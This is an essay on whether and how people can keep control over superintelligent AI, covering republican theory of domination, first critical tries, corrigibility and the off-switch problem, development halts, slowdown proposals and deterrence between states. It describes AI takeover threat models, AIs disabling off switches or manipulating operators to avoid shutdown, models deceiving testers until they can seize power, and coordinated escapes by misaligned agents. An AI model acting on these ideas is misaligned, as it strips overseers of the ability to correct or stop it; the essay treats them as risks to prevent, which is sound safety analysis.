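People might try to avoid domination by giving a superintelligence a limited job under constitutional rules. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests this idea by imagining a superintelligence with one official task, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so his test comes close to the benevolent case.

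He uses six dimensions, and tries each one on a human institution or an existing tool before applying it to the superintelligence:

| Dimension | Existing example | Problem with a superintelligence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A secret algorithm used in criminal sentencing | Citizens can't follow the reasons for its decisions | Needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its work for themselves | Depends on technical progress |
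| Corrigibility | Roman dictators | It could resist correction | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |
| Non-domination | The European Commission | It could interfere whatever the rules said | Needs new theory |
| Limits on scope | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Its success leads people to give it more tasks | Better design might help |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything that relies on it could fail at once | Better design might help |

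Four of the six show structural failures, which would persist however people built the system, though better design seems able to help with two of these. A legislature that sees the AI handle a treaty well might next put it in charge of fisheries, and then energy. As in gradual disempowerment, each step could be lawful and sensible, yet eventually the legislature would have little left to decide. Courts could enforce limits on the AI's role, and several AIs could check one another so that one failure didn't bring down the whole system.

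Rost thinks the other two failures need new political theory. On one influential view of legitimacy, governments must give reasons that citizens can assess, but that view wasn't meant for a ruler whose reasoning no human could follow. Pettit's remedy for domination is to let people contest decisions, but Rost doesn't think existing theory explains what it means to contest decisions against an opponent that far outperforms them.

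The analysis is most useful in explaining why normally independent checks would fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and choose a different one next time. With a superintelligence, people would need to be able to evaluate its work for themselves to follow its explanations, judge its answers and decide whether to punish it. If they lost that ability, they would lose all three checks. They might not even know whether they were measuring the right results, because only the AI might understand how the measurements related to what people cared about.

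Suppose each of three checks misses 20 percent of an institution's bad decisions. If the checks are independent, all three miss only 8 bad decisions in 1,000. If they all miss the same decisions, because nobody can understand them, 200 in 1,000 get through, and adding a fourth check with the same weakness wouldn't help.

Rost anticipates the objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail a test drawn from democratic theory. He replies that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions. This is only partly convincing, because he calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is large enough to break the mechanisms people use to hold institutions to account, so it is hardly surprising that those mechanisms break. His explanation of why they break together is more informative than the number of failures.

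People may also understand an advanced AI better than Rost expects. Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that chimpanzees can't understand people because they lack the symbolic language needed to represent complex ideas. People already have that language, along with sciences of physics, biology and the mind, so they might be able to understand an AI far more capable than they are. Rost accepts that better engineering could solve the legitimacy problem if the difficulty turned out to be a lack of tools for reading the AI's reasoning.

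Even if the villagers understood every step of the AI's reasoning, it would still dominate them, because they could not stop the bulldozers. Conversely, passengers can hold an airline accountable without knowing how to fly, because they can tell when their plane has landed in the wrong city and can have the airline punished for it.

### Whether unused power matters

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that Pettit has found a separate kind of unfreedom. As Goldwater describes their view, how unfree a slave is depends on how likely his master is to interfere, which is an empirical matter. Slaves are usually unfree because masters usually interfere, but a slave whose master almost certainly never will has lost less freedom.

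Suppose a kind AI has a one in a million chance each year of wrongly locking someone up, and a democratic government has a one in ten thousand chance. By these numbers alone, people are safer from wrongful imprisonment under the AI. Someone who insists on their right to overrule it seems to be asking for a hundred times as many wrongful imprisonments.

Republicans reply that people can make interference less likely by improving their master's character or by reducing his power over them, but that only reducing his power brings freedom. Alignment resembles improving his character, and outside control resembles reducing his power. Pettit adds that being under someone's power is a fact about the actual world. People have a complaint even if that person is unlikely to turn hostile, though they have more to worry about if he is likely to.

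Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, considers why the two sides might reach the same judgements about how free people are. They might be describing the same thing in different words, or two separate things that usually occur together. It is hard to tell with human rulers, because those with unlimited power have rarely left people alone for long. A reliably kind superintelligence would separate having power from being likely to abuse it much more clearly, since it would have complete power and only a tiny chance of abusing it.

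In practice, Carter and Kramer's view also gives people strong reasons to want a check on AI. Even if a benevolent AI has only a 0.1 percent chance of turning against people each year, the chance that it does so is about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. Nobody could be sure the yearly figure was right, and people who discovered it was too low could do nothing about it. The two sides would disagree mainly about an AI whose chance of turning against people was known to be zero. Even in that case, Sparrow comes close to agreeing with the critics, because he accepts that people would be free if the AI's design made harmful desires impossible.

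Others worry that Pettit's standard makes domination inescapable. Your neighbours could probably overpower you if they joined together, so if mere possibility is enough, you are already dominated and AI makes little difference. Pettit answers that neighbours who have never thought of acting together aren't an agent with power over you. They might become one, which is a different problem. Hostile customers in a café, by contrast, do dominate a visitor if each knows the others would back him up. Copies of one AI model could meet this condition without first agreeing to act together, because each might expect the rest to reason as it does.

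One might also doubt that software can dominate anyone. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm could reduce domination, partly because algorithms have no will of their own. This is plausible for a program that applies fixed tax rules, as long as citizens control whoever writes the rules, but less plausible for an AI that makes its own plans. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of the world, and AI agents increasingly fit that description.

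The philosopher Niko Kolodny would object for a different reason. He thinks people mainly complain about ranking below another person, and that only individual human beings can outrank one another in this sense. An AI that nobody could overrule might therefore leave everyone equal. Pettit replies that slaves surely complain more about what their masters can do to them than about their low rank. Equality with one another would be worth having for people under an all-powerful AI, but it wouldn't help them stop the AI.

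### AIs that bind one another

AIs might limit their own power. Bales suggests that AIs that care about people could build institutions to stop other AIs from controlling people, or at least to make any such control legitimate. No single AI could then do as it liked, and a person mistreated by one AI could appeal to a court of other AIs.

That would be an improvement, and people already protect children in a similar way. Children can't overrule adults, but laws against cruelty mean that other adults will stop a violent parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such laws as a gain in children's freedom, even though parents keep considerable power. People protected by AI courts would similarly be freer than people at the mercy of one AI.

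People would still depend on the AIs as a group. If the AIs could repeal the rules together and people could not stop them, the group would dominate people even though no single AI did. Children depend on adults in a similar way, but only until they grow up and get the vote. The arrangement would be safer if people held some power of their own, such as a veto that rival AIs had separate reasons to enforce.

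### Choosing safety and plenty

Many people might give up control in return for safety and plenty. A parent whose child is dying may care much more about a cure than about the eyeball test. Republicans can accept this, because freedom from domination is one good among others. Most people, for example, wouldn't want to live under laws that regulated every detail of their lives, even if they had full control over those laws. Sparrow concedes that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he would regard that prospect as a threat.

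The exchange would be easier to defend if people could reverse it. A patient under general anaesthetic gives the surgeon almost complete power during the operation, but wakes up afterwards and can sue. People who put an unstoppable AI in charge couldn't take that power back, and neither could anyone born later. A majority might also accept the exchange on behalf of a minority that had refused it.

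People may also be able to have both a cure and control. If an AI that they could still switch off would find the same cure five years later, keeping control would mean five more years of deaths from that disease. That would be terrible, but much less so than giving up the cure altogether, and people could weigh it against the chance of losing control forever.

### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

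Even if an AI knew better than people and could ignore their objections, it would not be entitled to ignore them. Your doctor may know far more than you do about your diet, but that gives her no right to control what you eat. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing better to having authority the "expert/boss fallacy", as Rost explains.

Courts already apply this distinction to software. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, as long as it didn't determine the sentence and came with warnings about its limits. Rost thinks this worked because judges could still form their own opinions. If an adviser were right nearly every time and nobody could follow its reasons, a judge who overruled it would look reckless, and its advice might in practice become an order.

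The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority provides a better defence of an AI ruler. On this theory, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, even if they can't follow its reasoning. Someone who wants to avoid floods has a reason to obey an AI that manages the rivers well. But people would need to judge the AI's record independently, and Rost points out that a superintelligence could influence the measures they used.

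Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers a different reason to accept AI rule. He has argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Estlund's point counts against succession if its only justification is that AI would be more intelligent. Inevitability doesn't justify it either, since death is also inevitable and that doesn't entitle anyone to kill people.

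A stronger argument for succession is that the AIs might matter morally themselves. Bales allows that if people already shared a society with AIs that had moral status, it might be just for the AIs to have most of the influence because there were more of them. But he points out that this doesn't make it desirable to create such a society. If a town of 1,000 people founded a settlement of a million next door, it would be wrong to deny the newcomers a vote on matters that affected both communities. But the town would not have wronged them by deciding not to found the settlement.

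## What follows for AI safety

People who don't want to depend on an AI's goodwill can still decide which AIs are built and under what rules. Step 1 of the argument from domination is nearly self-evident, so safety measures have to target the other steps. Some would prevent any AI from becoming able to defeat all means of enforcement combined (step 2). Alignment training would give an AI less reason to defeat them (step 3), and the contracts and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose might do the same. Other measures would make a party that nobody can overrule more likely to listen to people anyway (step 4).

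Alignment also has to work before people lose the power to correct an AI, so developers may have only one chance to get it right.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI so intelligent that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. One of his examples is an AI that could hack into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He accepts that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems first. He also thinks that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed, but a failure on the critical try would leave nobody alive to try again.

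The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the idea of a first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage. People are safe until an AI has this advantage, because no AI could take over even if it wanted to, but after that their safety depends on the AI choosing not to. The change may be gradual, with each new model having a better chance of taking over than the last. Even if an AI that could take over behaves well, a more powerful successor may not.

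Having only one try isn't alarming in itself. Carlsmith points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water could be deadly, but it almost never is. People have also done very difficult things right the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also depends on the claim that people can't learn enough from weaker AI.

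Good behavior in tests may not show how a model would behave if it could take over the world. A model that misbehaved in 1 percent of situations would pass 300 tests in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so 300 passes are fairly strong evidence that a model misbehaves less often than that. But this evidence covers only situations like those in the tests, and none of them gives the model a real chance to take over. Testers can tell a model that it controls the electricity grid, but they can't safely give it control. A weak AI that wanted power would have reason to behave well until it could succeed in taking it.

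More capable models may also be better at fooling testers. In *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026), a researcher at an AI company predicts that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods will then "sort of go out the window".

Critics reply that developers will build many models between harmless ones and an AI stronger than the rest of humanity combined, each somewhat more capable than the last, and will learn from what goes wrong. On this view, developers would have many chances to learn before any AI could permanently disempower people. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* bases a strategy on this hope. It argues that even if developers can't solve alignment, they can learn to catch and fix misaligned models, much as bumpers keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The record so far is not bad, since *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved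 problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned".

Gradual progress helps most if a misaligned AI acts too early. For example, five successive models might have a 0, 1, 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of taking over if they tried. If the third one tries, people will probably stop it and learn a great deal, but they get no warning if no misaligned model tries until the fifth.

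Waiting is risky for the AI too, because developers may replace it with a model that has different goals. A model that expects to last six months can't wait two years, unless it can pass its goals on to its successors. Developers can therefore make early, survivable failures more likely by replacing models often and by preventing each model from influencing its successor's training. Preventing that influence is getting harder as AI does more of the research.

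The safeguards people need also depend on how many AIs a takeover would involve. Carlsmith distinguishes four cases:

| Kind of advantage | What would disempower people | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI succeeds without help from other AIs | Spread power and improve defences so that no single AI is strong enough |
| Coordination | Several AIs act together | Rely less on AIs to contain other AIs, and stop them from coordinating |
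| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power separately at about the same time | Very little, since blocking communication isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power separately over a longer period | Catch and correct each one before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent the first case, and should try to. The second is harder to prevent, because the best way to contain one superintelligent AI may be to use others, which could then join it. Isolating the AIs might help, though the agents in the Hugging Face attack got around their isolation. AIs could also act at the same time without any plan, if a war or natural disaster gave many of them an opportunity. If one AI instead escaped six months before another, people would at least have time to deal with the first.

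### An AI that accepts correction

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that a corrigible AI should accept correction and shutdown. It should also avoid deceiving or manipulating its operators, repair its safety measures or at least report that they have broken, and pass on the same disposition to any AI it creates. These additional conditions matter because an AI can avoid shutdown without disabling its off switch, for example by persuading the operator that nothing is wrong.

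Corrigibility targets step 4. As long as developers can switch off a model whether or not it cooperates, its corrigibility mostly saves them trouble. Once they can't, corrigibility may be the only thing that lets them fix a mistake in the AI's other goals.

An AI that lets people shut it down is hard to build because most goals give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. If a model expects 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone shuts it down, it gains by disabling its off switch. If its designers instead award it 12 points for shutting down, it gains by frightening people into pressing the switch. Awarding exactly 10 makes it indifferent, but then it has no reason to repair a broken switch.

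Another approach is to make the AI unsure what people want, so that it treats an attempt to switch it off as useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses this idea. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if it is good for people and −10 if it is bad, and people judge such plans correctly 95 percent of the time. If the AI thinks the plan has a 60 percent chance of being good, acting without permission is worth 2 on average, and letting people decide is worth 5.5. If the AI is 99 percent sure the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and letting people decide is worth 9.4. The AI then has a reason to overrule them, and a superintelligence might often be that sure.

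Corrigibility is also hard to verify. An AI that can't resist correction will accept it whether or not it is corrigible, and an AI that could resist successfully is too dangerous to test. Developers can look for indirect evidence, for example by checking whether a model resists when it wrongly believes it would succeed, or by using tools that read its internal activity to detect a plan to comply only for now. But the model may recognize the first check as a test, and the tools aren't yet reliable enough for the second.

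If developers can't verify an AI's disposition, they have a strong reason not to make it so capable that only its disposition protects people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman similarly call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Altman and Brockman's warning that even if alignment succeeds perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

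### Halting AI development

A halt would target step 2 by keeping AI below the level at which it could defeat every means of enforcement. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list 35 measures that governments could use. They think 15 of these face no technological hurdles. Examples are tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centres, and shutting down chip factories in a way that other countries can confirm. Another 12 need significant work, such as securing model weights against theft. The remaining 8 don't have even a working prototype. They include chips that can prove where they are and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes.

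A halt becomes harder the longer governments wait. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, governments can concentrate on large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips. Afterwards, they also have to control who runs the model. Barnett and colleagues describe one plan that would stop the production of new AI chips, because rival countries could easily check that the factories had closed. But existing chips would stay in use, so the plan would work only if governments adopted it early enough.

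*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and would approve and monitor those using between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train a model on that scale again, though people could keep using existing ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

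The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without any monitoring. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates a sixfold annual improvement, which would shorten this to about two and a half years.

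Scher and colleagues accept that the drawbacks would be large. People would give up the benefits of better AI, possibly for decades. The United States would lose its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. Governments could also abuse their power to monitor computers and track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course threatens freedom more, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a strong answer if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off or impossible, people would have accepted the surveillance for very little benefit.

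In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. Feasibility is a serious problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They say the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet, so they suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust.

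Ending the halt safely would be difficult too. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, among other conditions. But that experience would come from models below the limit, so the first developer to exceed it would still face a critical try, though with much more knowledge than developers have now.

Hardening infrastructure also targets step 2, without limiting AI itself. Engineers would protect power grids, water systems, laboratories and communications against attack, and keep manual backups so that people could switch AI off without losing essential services. A country can do this alone, and it also helps against human attackers. However, an attacker may need only one weak point. If each of 1,000 substations has a 99.9 percent chance of withstanding an attack, there is only a 37 percent chance that they all do. Engineers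 therefore have to design the grid to survive the loss of several substations.

Scher and colleagues object that attack may stay easier than defence in some areas, such as biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually win, AI may learn to attack before they have finished hardening. These are good reasons not to rely on hardening alone. It is still worth doing, because it would make many attacks slower and easier to notice.

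### Slowing down

Since July 2026, much of the debate has been about slowing AI down instead of stopping it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, explained that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world doesn't yet have the means to slow down together.

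Amodei (2026) went further in September, calling for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, which he compares to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He made the call because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet.

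In November he outlined a US law with five elements. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and regulate the pace of the most advanced development more generally. According to VandeHei and Allen, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

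The wait would matter most if AI made research extremely fast. If AI could develop a new model in 10 days, a company could go through 36 generations in a year. If it had to wait 90 days before using each new model for research, it would get through only three or four. But the company could still try to make each generation a bigger advance over the last, and the tests and the power to block training would have to deal with that.

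David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that suit its biggest companies. He argued that large AI companies can afford the fixed costs but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A $10 million audit would take 0.02 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, and all the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by exempting less capable models. But safety advocates warn that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

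In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's argument supports having people outside the industry write the rules, whereas Sacks's objection supports having fewer rules. Amodei's stake in the outcome is a reason to examine the details of his plan, but it doesn't show that slowing down would be useless.

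The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has endorsed Burnham's call. To be enforceable, the compact would need support from the United States and China, as well as laws and inspectors to back its principles.

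| Proposal | What it would require | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | US and Chinese leadership, chip tracking, research bans and worldwide enforcement | A draft without political backing |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for an international effort to develop the tools | A request with 1,171 signatories |
| Amodei's legislation | An act of Congress, and officials able to judge models and block training | An outline; Anthropic has begun some parts voluntarily |
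| OpenAI's capability limits | Agreed measures of capability, and proof that safeguards work before each new threshold | A company proposal |
| Manchester Compact | Agreement among the G20, then national enforcement | Britain plans to seek it in 2027 |

Voluntary promises have come faster than laws. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that US legislation has largely stalled but could advance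 when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist it.

### Deterrence between states

A country might refuse to slow down because it fears that a rival will reach superintelligence first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that countries deter each other from seeking a monopoly by threatening to sabotage any AI project that attempts it. The sabotage might begin with secretly degrading training runs and would ultimately extend to destroying data centres. The strategy is named "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. MAIM targets step 2 by stopping any country, or any AI it builds, from getting far enough ahead.

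Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible. Without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory. Neither would know exactly when to attack, since no obvious threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack could also prevent it.

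False alarms would make this kind of deterrence especially dangerous. If there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and spies judge this correctly 90 percent of the time, about two out of three alarms will be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually start a war by mistake. Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, not because each promised to attack first.

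He would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence, keep up in AI development, and make their societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for RAND, proposes a related approach. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare countermeasures against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could ride out whatever happened without a disaster. The strategy doesn't aim to win the AI race or slow it down.

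Mazarr's plan is much less likely than MAIM to start a war, but it depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, as he expects. If one country suddenly gained a decisive advantage, its rivals' resilience might not be enough. The plan could also make an AI harder for its own country to stop. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that an enemy can't destroy it, but people who lose control of an AI need to find its computers quickly. Inspectors enforcing MIRI's treaty would need to find them too. Governments could reduce this problem by protecting data centres against outside attack while keeping a complete register of them and an independent way to cut off their power.

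### A few developers or many

Restricting powerful AI to a few supervised developers would give inspectors fewer places to watch, but it would also give whoever controlled those developers more power over everyone else. Letting many people build it would weaken any monopoly but create more chances to lose control of it.

If three closely supervised developers each have a 2 percent chance of losing control of an AI in a given year, the chance that at least one loses control is about 6 percent. For a hundred developers with a 0.5 percent chance each, it is 39 percent. However, one escape might do less harm among a hundred developers, because the other 99 would have AI of similar strength to use against it. With three developers, there might be only two with comparable AI to use against an escaped AI, or against a chief executive who used a company's AI to seize power.

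Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience over nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. They think nonproliferation is brittle because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and the cost keeps falling. If a restricted model leaked, a society that had relied on keeping it secret would have few other defences. If most hospitals and banks used the same few approved models, one flaw could affect them all. Enforcement would also have to become more intrusive as training became cheaper. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because they recognise this last problem.

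Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer resilience because people disagree so much about AI's future, and many ways of strengthening defences are useful whoever is right. Their case is strongest when the threat is people misusing widely available models, since defenders can use similar models. It is weaker when the threat is an AI far ahead of all the others, because people can recover from a disaster only if they still have enough power to do so.

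Some policies could reduce both dangers. Governments could let people use existing models widely while restricting who trains stronger ones, as MIRI's treaty would. Outside evaluators with the access Amodei describes could watch for misaligned models and for executives who tried to give a model secret loyalties. A limit on capability would go further, because there would be no superintelligence that could dominate people or help a company do so. The officials who enforced the limit would gain power over chips and researchers, but much less power than a superintelligence would give them.

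Governments could also keep the most powerful AI in a few places but divide control of it. For example, a training run might need approval from three of five independent organisations, while any one could stop it. If each organisation had a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more were corrupt would be under 1 percent. If each had a 20 percent chance of missing a danger, all five would miss it only about 0.03 percent of the time. The drawback would be more unnecessary stops. If each had a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, there would be a 23 percent chance of at least one.

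These figures hold only if the five organisations make mistakes independently. They might not if they all relied on the same AI for advice or if one government appointed them all. The organisations would also need physical control over something the training run required, such as the data centre's power supply, so that neither the company nor the AI could continue the run without them.
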